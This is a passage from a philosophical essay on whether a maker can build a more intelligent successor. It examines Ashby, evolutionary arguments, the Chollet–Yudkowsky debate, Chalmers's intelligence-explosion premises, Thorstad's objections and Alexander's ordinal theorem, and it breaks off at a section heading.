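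Ashby thought that real problems usually have structure that a solver can exploit. Many systems consist of parts that affect one another only slightly, at least some of the time, so a solver can deal with them one by one. Small changes also tend to have small effects. An aircraft designer who makes a wing slightly longer gets slightly different lift, and can keep adjusting the length in whichever direction helps. But in chess, moving a rook by one square can turn a won position into a lost one, so Ashby thought chess might be a misleading test of a mechanical brain.

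He also recommended searching in a model rather than in the thing itself. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams looked for the cause with pencil and paper and located Neptune in a few months. Searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. The method requires an accurate model, which Newton's laws gave them. Nobody has an equally good model of a society, and trying thousands of policies on a real one would be intolerable.

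People can easily overestimate how long a search will take. Ashby supposed that each side in a chess game has ten pieces with about six moves each, and estimated that two moves by each side could be played in about 6⁴⁰ ways. A machine examining a million possibilities a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ years to check them all. But this calculation assumes that all ten pieces move every turn, when a player moves only one. With about 60 moves to choose from each turn, there are about 60⁴, or 13 million, possibilities, which the same machine could check in 13 seconds. Ashby called his estimate very crude and suspected that it was too high.

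At the other extreme, each question halves the possibilities. Sixteen such questions are enough to find any name in a directory of 50,000, and no yes-or-no method can guarantee success with fewer. If each test can only accept or reject a single name, and the names are in no useful order, the average search takes about 25,000 tests. Where a real problem falls between these extremes depends on its structure. Ashby claimed only, and correctly, that the worst case does not rule the method out. Nobody can therefore dismiss selection amplification just because there are many combinations, or assume it will succeed on a problem whose structure is unknown.

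### What the maker has to be able to check

The maker doesn't need to know the answer to use this method, but he does need a test he can apply. He often has one, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. Nearly a hundred years later, Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 times 6,700,417. A child who can do long multiplication can confirm this in a couple of minutes, although a great mathematician had missed it. The same child could give several machines large numbers to factor, multiply out their answers, and so select a machine that is better than Fermat at finding divisors.

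P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution to those problems is easier than finding one, but nobody has proved it.

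Some answers are hard to check. Anyone can measure a delivery route and confirm that it is under 500 kilometres, but confirming that it is the shortest possible route requires ruling out all the others. A weak chess player can tell which of two machines won a game, because he can recognise checkmate, but not which of two commentaries on the game is more perceptive, because that takes judgment he lacks. The results that matter from an economic policy may take thirty years to appear, and by then so much else will have changed that nobody can tell what the policy contributed.

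A test can also be easy to apply and still be the wrong test. Ashby gave the example of a maker who might ask for a society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a yearly income of more than £500 for every family. A government could meet all three conditions by deporting the poor. Ashby's machine would stop at that arrangement if it reached it first, because it stops at any state that passes the test. A human planner would object, but only because he wants many things that he did not write down.

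These limits matter if the maker wants a successor that is more intelligent by a demanding standard. He can select for success at problems whose solutions he can check but could not find, including factorisation, games, and mathematical proofs written so that a simple program can verify every line. A successor selected this way can surpass him at those problems, and its advantage is more than speed if it finds better answers while examining fewer possibilities than he would. It will not necessarily be better at politics or at deciding which problems are worth solving. The maker cannot test for those abilities, so he has to hope they come with the ones he can test.

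### Natural selection as an existence proof

Ashby thought his problem-solver worked in formally the same way as natural selection. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it has produced people who can do mathematics. If the negative case is that greater intelligence can never come from less, this is a counterexample.

Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have drawn a stronger conclusion from it. They argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably do so too, and before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and bats had shown to be possible long before people built aeroplanes. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines these arguments. In one version, evolution is evidence that the problem cannot be extremely hard. In another, engineers would repeat the process by letting programs mutate and compete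 on a fast computer.

The analogy is weakest on intention, because nobody chose the aim of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom think a deliberate maker would have an advantage here. Natural selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the extra energy and longer maturation that a larger brain requires. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of the selection on Earth went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and lethal mutations keep recurring because evolution has no record of earlier failures. An engineer could ignore all this, select directly for problem-solving, and order the tests by difficulty so that the next step is always within reach.

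But having an aim also means that an engineer has to write a test for intelligence, which natural selection never needed, and the test can go wrong in any of the ways tests do. The engineer also has to provide an environment for the creatures. Natural selection had real physics to work with, and simulating it in detail would take an impractical amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary, and think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning might work better. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

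### How many trials it took

Evolution had a vast number of trials. To estimate what it would cost to repeat them, Shulman and Bostrom counted nerve cells. They started with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, generously assigned each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. This gives 10²⁵ neurons. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, if the whole run had to finish in one year. Depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, they put the answer between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ arithmetical operations a second. (The inputs they list actually give a lower limit of around 10³⁴, which makes matters worse.)

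When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer could do 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest now exceed 10¹⁸, and the largest collections of AI chips do considerably more at lower precision, but even 10³¹ is still far out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom said that, for all anyone knew, a more efficient search might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. That range is too wide for the calculation to support or rule out a plan to evolve intelligence in a computer. The calculation does show that copying evolution by brute force would fail, so a maker would have to improve on evolution's method as well as imitate it.

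### A history that had to succeed

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. We therefore seem unable to tell which possibility is true just from the fact that humans evolved, much as we couldn't work out the odds of winning a lottery by interviewing only the winners.

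Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if randomly selected from all observers of some suitable kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Since all of them see a successful history in both cases, the success is no evidence for either. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence also favours theories with many observers. The easy case has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers, so this assumption favours it by about that factor, whatever biologists discover.

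It seems suspicious to settle a question about biology without looking at any biological evidence. The same assumption also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. Those who find this unacceptable need evidence that does not depend on our own success, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss two kinds.

Intelligence has also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans would exist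 whether or not octopuses and crows were clever, so these cases are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable one without extraordinary luck. They don't show whether the nervous system itself was a lucky accident, since all these animals inherited one from the same ancestor. Crow brains may also work in a way that cannot develop into anything like human intelligence.

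The other evidence is timing. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and the public hears only of burglars who succeed. In these reports, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will seem to take about the same time, because both must have opened within the hour. But the time left at the end tends to be about as long as the gaps between opening the hard locks, so if there were hundreds of hard locks, a successful burglar would almost always finish with only seconds to spare.

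The Earth will probably remain habitable for at most about another billion years. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if there had been seven very improbable steps on the way to human intelligence, only 21% of the planets that succeeded would have done so as early as the Earth did. Many more steps would be hard to reconcile with the date of our arrival. On the same model, at most one such step is likely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But this limits the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was, so a single almost impossible step long ago would still fit the record.

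These doubts do not undermine the existence proof, because even one lucky success shows that a process can produce something more intelligent than whatever started it. They do weaken any inference from evolution about how easily a deliberate maker could succeed. Such a maker also starts further along than evolution did, with brains to study rather than only chemistry. Breeders deliberately select animals, and would-be parents can now have embryos ranked by their genes, but both start with genomes produced almost entirely by evolution.

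A human maker also wants a mind clearly beyond the human range, which evolution has not produced. The history of life shows that selection can produce human intelligence. To go further by the same method, the maker would need a series of problems that become harder than any he can solve, but whose solutions he can still check. Slightly better candidates would also have to do slightly better on these problems.

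## The case that many makers and many steps can do what one maker cannot

A single maker has one lifetime and a limited stock of ideas, but he rarely has to start from nothing or finish the work himself. A society can accumulate improvements over centuries, until an ordinary member can make something that no genius could have made alone. Makers can also work in a chain, with each new mind making a slightly better one. People who hold the third position rely on one or both of these processes.

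### Hume's shipbuilder

David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779 after his death, contains a classic example of many makers doing what one could not. In Part V, the sceptic Philo attacks the argument from design, which Ashby later connected with his chess machine. Philo says that anyone who looks at a ship will think highly of the carpenter who built something so complicated, useful and beautiful, but will then find that he is "a stupid mechanic" who copied other people. The shipbuilding he copied had improved over many ages of trials, mistakes, corrections and arguments.

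If Philo is right about ships, people of modest ability can produce something far better than any of them could have planned, though he himself wants to show that nobody can infer a maker's wisdom from the quality of his work. He adds that many people join to build a house or a city, and that the more makers share the work, the less ability each needs.

Shipbuilders can together gain an ability that was not already spread among them, because a carpenter need not understand an improvement to contribute it. One carpenter makes a keel deeper because his timber happens to be that shape, the ship survives a storm that sinks others, and his neighbours copy it. They have learned something about keels that none of them knew. This is outside information in the same sense as the results of Ashby's chess games, except that it accumulates over many lifetimes.

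### An experiment with wheels

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They gave people a wheel with a weight that could slide along each of its four spokes, and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Weights near the centre make a wheel easier to spin, but an uneven arrangement can give it a better start, so the best arrangement isn't obvious.

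The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the speeds to the next person. Across 14 chains, the wheels became faster from one person to the next. The researchers also showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. Those at the end of the chains answered no better than those at the beginning, so they had inherited a faster wheel without learning why it was faster.

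In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this did not noticeably change the speed of the wheels. Most participants wrote about only one of the two factors. Those who received a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of arrangements and tended to neglect the other factor.

A chain makes 25 attempts and each of its members only five, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts. Derex and Robert Boyd made a fairer comparison in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), where people built virtual objects on a computer, either alone or in groups that could share what they found. In the same amount of time, groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could. Derex and Boyd also compared people with simple learning programs and found that human reasoning was important for producing innovations. A carpenter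 can therefore copy a design without being intelligent, but it helps if some of the carpenters before him were intelligent.

### Civilization as the maker

In 2017, François Chollet, a Google software engineer and creator of a popular programming library for AI, applied similar reasoning to the making of minds. He begins his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* by observing that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He concludes that a single brain cannot do it in a lifetime.

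Chollet's explanation is that most human ability lies outside the brain. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. People today have similar brains but also have books, mathematics, computers and one another. Chollet thinks that civilization as a whole may eventually create an AI more intelligent than a single human, but that this AI will be no more able than a person to make something greater than itself. He expects it to contribute to civilization as people do, and civilization to go on improving AI at roughly its usual pace.

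Despite the essay's title, Chollet therefore accepts that limited minds can make a greater one if there are enough of them. But he denies that the greater mind could then quickly make a still greater one alone.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. Hume's shipbuilders improved their techne while their brains stayed the same. A more intelligent successor would have to be a better mind in its own right, but people may come to build one by improving their techne.

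Chollet's opening observation shows at most that one brain cannot build a mind without the right tools. Almost none of those billions of people tried to build one, and until the 1940s none of them had an electronic computer. The observation leaves open what one brain could do with the right tools.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He claimed that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, but he did not claim to prove that one will happen.

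Chollet had argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems, because it has patterns. He compared ways of predicting a coin that lands heads 73% of the time:

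- A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for this coin and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at one half, gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred tosses, and would also work for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
- A person can notice a sequence that keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

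Each of these predictors handles a wider range of patterns than the one before. No predictor handles every conceivable sequence, but some are much more general than others in a world like ours. This seems to fully answer the argument from the theorem.

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an upbringing, so improving a brain on its own achieves little. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience, but replied that it may not need much. Human Go masters learn from other people and a huge store of recorded games, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. Chollet could answer that Go is unusually easy to learn this way, because the rules are fixed and the program can determine who won without any data from outside the computer.

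Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world, so a machine with a superhuman brain would not either. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all much the same size and built on the same plan, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different brain could do. Humans differ more from chimpanzees than from each other, and only humans have built rockets.

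This comparison supports both of them. Chimpanzees would not build rockets however long they had, so a better brain can matter enormously. But humans had roughly their present brains for about 200,000 years before they reached the Moon, which is hard to explain unless accumulated culture also matters enormously.

Yudkowsky asked why one machine could not outdo all of civilization at making minds, when programs had already outdone it at chess and Go. He also cited a game of chess that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with four chess masters to guide them. Yudkowsky concluded that people combine their abilities inefficiently, partly because speech is such a slow way to connect brains. One game is thin evidence, and discussion followed by a vote is a poor way to run a research programme, but the example still counts against the idea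 that a thousand makers have a thousand times the ability of one.

### Does a self-improving society speed up?

The most important disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky is about speed. Chollet pointed out that many systems already improve themselves. Better robots build better robots, investors reinvest their profits, and scientists invent computers that help other scientists. He claimed that such systems usually improve at a constant rate or level off, because improving one part turns another part into a bottleneck.

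Chollet explained this further in *François Chollet*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He described a device that measures its own acceleration and produces more thrust in proportion. It will not reach infinite speed, because air resistance rises too. Science also gets harder as it advances, because the easy discoveries come first, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, and experiments become more expensive. Chollet cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more. The total significance per decade was roughly flat, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. Chollet added that he was questioning a popular story, not offering a proof.

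Yudkowsky thought that the exponential growth of world GDP refuted the general claim. He broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, but blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified mind to have the same trouble. The computer scientist Boaz Barak liked parts of Chollet's essay, but said that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make more.

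GDP and expert ratings of discoveries may measure different things. GDP counts what an economy produces, and it can grow because there are more workers and machines. Experts rate how important a discovery is, and their ratings may not reflect that people now know many times more than they did. But even if Chollet is right that progress is linear, a society will eventually pass any fixed level of ability, including that of its cleverest member. Linear progress would rule out an explosion but not a more intelligent successor.

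### Has Chollet changed his mind?

In 2025, eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years* reported that he had cut his estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) from ten years to five. His reason was that AI systems had begun to adapt to new problems instead of reapplying memorised patterns. He apparently has not changed his view on whether intelligence can increase without limit.

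Chollet also described a society of machines in which an AI agent would learn a new task, break its solution into reusable parts, and upload them to a library where millions of other agents could use them at once. These agents would pass on improvements almost immediately, whereas Hume's carpenters had to copy one another's ships by eye over generations. This weakens one of the obstacles Chollet had emphasised in science.

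In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet gives a different reason to doubt unlimited growth. He now describes intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into general knowledge. This efficiency has a maximum, so increasing intelligence is like "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, and a ball that is already quite round can't get much rounder. Chollet thinks machines will have better memory and speed, but that people can mostly get these from tools.

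Towell accepts that there is a maximum but thinks the last part is wrong. A notebook can store 500 facts, but a person can still consider only about seven at a time, so he may miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on how a great many parts affect one another. A wider working memory may not explain AlphaFold's success, since the program also learned from a large collection of known proteins. But if Towell is right, then on some problems a million people with notebooks cannot replace one mind that can consider more at once.

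### Good's argument

The idea of a chain of makers goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

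In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers argues that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than itself. It can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design, and because humans designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than that best.

The argument is ingenious and can be repeated for every later machine, but "humans" has to mean the same thing throughout. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, whereas a society with centuries of accumulated technical knowledge built it. A machine might be a better designer than any single engineer and still be worse than all the engineers, libraries and factories that produced it. Chollet's argument is strongest here. The machine also has to be better than its makers at designing minds, and a better mind has to be possible, just as a machine that plays noughts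 and crosses perfectly cannot design one that plays it better.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers develops Good's idea into a longer argument with three premises:

1. People will build an AI about as intelligent as a human.
2. If they do, an AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, an AI far beyond human intelligence will follow soon after.

He uses "far beyond" to mean at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allows for exceptions, such as a disaster or a decision by people or machines not to continue.

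His first premise relies partly on evidence from evolution, which is subject to Shulman and Bostrom's doubts about luck. He also argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. We can't tell from either argument how difficult the work will be.

To support the second premise, Chalmers uses the idea of an *extendible method*, a way of making minds that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. If engineers reach human-level intelligence by writing programs or training them, they can probably exceed it by writing better programs or training them better. Chalmers contrasts this with ordinary human reproduction, which produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Parents don't control the design of their child's brain, so they can't improve it by getting better at what they do. Genetic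 engineering might change this.

Simulating a brain has a similar drawback, because once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate only makes it more like the original. The premise therefore depends on how people build human-level AI, not only on whether they do. It also assumes that the method will keep producing improvements beyond about human level, which it might not if the makers relied on human examples or on tests that only humans could mark.

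The third premise depends on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers gives the example of Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, yet helped design the computer, while the average person has designed nothing of comparable importance.

### How the gains add up

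Suppose ability could be measured on a scale where percentages make sense, which neither IQ nor any other familiar test provides. Suppose also that people score 100 and can make a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% more able than its makers, so by the proportionality thesis it can make a machine at least 10% better than the best they could make, with a score of at least 121. That machine can make one that scores at least 133, and after twenty steps the score is at least 100 × 1.1²⁰, or about 673.

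Now suppose instead that a designer who is 10% more able makes a product only 5% better than the previous best, and that a designer who is 5% more able makes one only 2.5% better. The gain halves at every step, as in Walsh's series, and the total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

which never exceeds about 1.21. Every machine in this chain successfully makes a more intelligent one, but the whole chain never gets much more than 21% beyond its human makers.

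In one intermediate case, each step's gain is the first gain divided by the step number, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Ability then grows without limit, but it takes about 620 steps to double and more than 100 million to reach 6.7 times its starting value.

| Ability, starting from 1 | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain stays at 10% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
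| Gain is 10% divided by the number of the step | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| Gain halves each time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

All three chains begin the same way, so seeing people build a machine 10% more able than themselves would not be enough to tell which chain had started.

How long each step takes matters too. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, points out in a blog post that money in a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially without a "wealth explosion". At that rate, the money takes about 70 years to double. Twenty steps of 10% take twenty years if each machine needs a year to make the next one, and less than five months if each needs a week. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is possible only if the time for each generation rapidly approaches zero. The paper also describes growth that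 is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so "explosion" can refer to several different kinds of growth.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that self-improving machines would cause a sharp break in human history. Harris explains in *Summary* that the hypothesis requires AI to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within years or months. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

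Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing may show that a difference in intelligence had a large effect on design at one time and at one level, but the argument needs this to be true at every level the chain passes through. He also says that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and did not design the first computer.

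Chalmers's paper partly answers the second complaint by suggesting that the self-improving capacity need not be general intelligence. It could be programming skill, for instance, provided that other abilities improve along with it. But that condition is an added assumption, because a machine could become a better programmer without getting better at politics. I don't see that he has any answer to the first complaint, and the table shows how much depends on it.

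Thorstad's best evidence is the diminishing returns to research on computer chips. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research became roughly eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and money. This also undermines an argument by Nick Bostrom that growing effort by machines would produce faster doublings, because he assumed that steady effort had produced the earlier ones.

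The strongest reply to Thorstad draws on the same figures. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If the researchers were computer programs, twice the computing capacity could run twice as many of them. Research effort would then grow much faster than the difficulty of the problem, and progress could speed up despite diminishing returns. This assumes that more copies of a researcher are as useful as more human researchers were, and that money, factories and energy keep up. Thorstad especially doubts the second assumption, because putting more transistors into the same space becomes physically harder as well as more expensive.

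He also argues that ability grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. One study he cites found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But whether gains are linear depends on the unit of measurement. In chess, a player rated 400 points above his opponent can expect to score about ten times as much. A player who gains 400 rating points every decade improves linearly on the rating scale, but his odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, so the study can't settle whether ability grows in proportion to computing power.

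Bottlenecks are a harder objection to answer. Suppose that half the time needed to make a better AI goes into thinking and half into waiting for experiments. Even a machine that thinks infinitely fast would only double the rate of progress. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of limit but thinks waiting is a much smaller share of the work. He guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times faster, which assumes that only about 2% of the work would not speed up. He also thinks that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, as people did when they kept increasing food production after the Middle Ages.

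Others expect delays to prevent runaway improvement. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the process can run away only if models can keep improving themselves, each improvement makes the next one larger, and the process loses no efficiency. It predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* identifies data as one likely source of delay. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimates that the present self-improvement loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

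The size of a bottleneck also depends on what the next successor must do well, because makers can test a chess program overnight but not an economic policy.

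## The case that a greater successor can be built but not vouched for

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about something like a person with artificially amplified intelligence. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to see this as a problem for any writer who imagines an intelligence greater than his own. To know exactly how such a character would think, the writer would have to be that intelligent himself.

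*Vinge's Law* gives Yudkowsky's chess version of the point. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict all its moves. People who hold the fourth position think something similar is true of makers in general. They believe a successor can surpass its maker only if the maker does not fully understand it or cannot prove it is sound.

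### Predicting moves and predicting results

One objection, which also appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes. Someone who checked one position a minute, without sleeping, would need almost 70,000 years to predict a single move. But he could then play that move himself, so in a game without a clock he would be as good as Deep Blue. Vinge's point still holds, but it covers differences in speed as well as judgment, so a maker who cannot predict a machine may only be slower than it is.

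People can also predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, notes that Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would play against Kasparov. They knew how it searched through possible moves, and this gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and be good at it.

A maker can sometimes understand a successor completely, prove that it is sound, and still lose to it. A weak player who programs a chess endgame table can prove that it never makes a mistake, because the program works out every result backward from checkmate. He can guarantee a 500-move win without being able to predict its moves.

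This works because the programmer can say exactly what counts as success, and because the rules of chess never change. Neither is true for a general mind. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on the general case by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who argue that an agent has to reason about a more intelligent successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent. The agent's reasons for trusting the successor must then cover actions the agent has never thought of, and some theorems in logic suggest that even a perfect reasoner would struggle to find such reasons.

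### Programs that print programs

The theorem closest to the question comes from Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander 2020) argues that, under idealized assumptions, an artificial general intelligence cannot create a more intelligent one without outside help.

He compares minds using *ordinals*, which are numbers that mark positions in an order. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all of them, and ω + 1 comes after that.

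Alexander wanted to model the ability to make things that can themselves make things, so he considered programs that print other programs. A program belongs to his collection if everything it prints does too. The definition is recursive and starts with programs that print nothing, which meet the condition automatically. The rank of a program is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs it prints.

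| Program | What it prints | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The program of rank 0 | 1 |
| Print the program of rank 1 | The program of rank 1 | 2 |
| A loop that continues this pattern forever | Programs of rank 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | ω |
| Print the loop | The program of rank ω | ω + 1 |

The loop cannot have a finite rank, because it prints programs of every finite rank. A program that prints a copy of itself is not in the collection, because it would need a rank greater than its own.

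Instead of writing programs of rank ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on one at a time, a person can notice the pattern and write a program with a second loop that prints them all. That program has rank ω · 2. Further patterns lead to ω · 3, then to ω², and far beyond. Alexander thinks each big jump takes some new creativity. No mechanical procedure can list exactly the programs in the collection, because a program that did so would belong to the collection and would have to print itself.

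Every descent through the ordinals ends, even though the ordinals go up forever. The first step down from ω has to be to some finite number, which can be as large as one likes. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. Someone who starts at ω + 1 can step down to ω first, but this only postpones the choice of a finite number.

### Why the maker ranks above its successor

Alexander's agents are idealized. An agent *knows* a statement if it would list that statement when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. It also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A *truthful* agent knows only true things. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program it knows to be in the collection. If it knew only that the first three programs in the table were in the collection, its level would be 3.

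Suppose that a truthful maker X creates a truthful successor Y, and that X knows Y's code and also knows that Y is truthful. Alexander proves as follows that X has a higher level than Y:

1. X writes a program P that simulates Y, tells the simulated Y to list forever the programs it knows to be in the collection, and prints the list. X can write P because it has Y's code.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints belongs to the collection.
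3. A program belongs to the collection if everything it prints does. X therefore knows that P belongs to it.
4. P's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of everything on Y's list, which is Y's level.
5. X's level is greater than the rank of every program that X knows to be in the collection, including P. So X's level is greater than Y's.

For example, if Y knows about programs of every finite rank but none higher, Y's level is ω. P then has rank ω, and X's level is at least ω + 1. X only has to paste Y's code into a short program and reason about the resulting program. It doesn't have to run P, which might take far too long.

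If Y makes a successor in the same way, that successor ranks below Y, and each later successor ranks below its maker. The levels form a descending sequence of ordinals, so the line must end after finitely many generations. This is the degenerative making that von Neumann's factory example only suggested, but Alexander has a proof of it.

### What the theorem leaves open

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, in which Alexander first published the proof, cites a remark by the logician Kurt Gödel that a creator must know all the properties of his creatures, because they have only those he gave them. Turing would have recognised the fallacy, because real makers do not see every consequence of what they know. Alexander's agents see every consequence by definition, so they already know the answer to Turing's puzzle about the digits and the best move in every chess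 ending. The theorem therefore sets a limit for makers who have nothing left to work out, and no real maker is in that position.

Alexander accepts that the successor may be faster than its maker and better at practical problems. He thinks a line of successors might seem to improve for some time while its knowledge declined. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, which grows new ones. The hydra seems to be winning, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that it always dies if the player keeps cutting.

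The theorem also doesn't apply to two makers who hide parts of the code from each other, because neither of them can write P. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law, a principle in biology that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another. But if a single maker created both of them and can work out from their code what they will make together, their joint successor still ranks below that first maker.

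Choosing a successor at random does not let X vouch for one greater than itself. Suppose X picks Y at random from a list of candidates and knows that Y will be truthful, whichever candidate is picked. X must then know that every candidate is truthful, so they all rank below X. Bigelow made a similar complaint about Ashby's chess machine.

Outside information is more promising. A mathematics professor might tell the successor about a program of very high rank. Alexander replies that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, so somebody could tell the maker what they were, and the proof would work again. But this reply depends on giving the maker the same outside information, and a maker without it can fall behind.

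The maker can also create a successor without being certain that it is truthful. Engineers who have trained a language model have its complete code, including every weight, but they do not know that it is truthful, and they usually know that it is not. Parents do not have their child's code and cannot be sure that the child will never believe anything false. The theorem applies to neither case, so it does not limit how far the model or the child can surpass its makers.

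### Is it a measure of intelligence?

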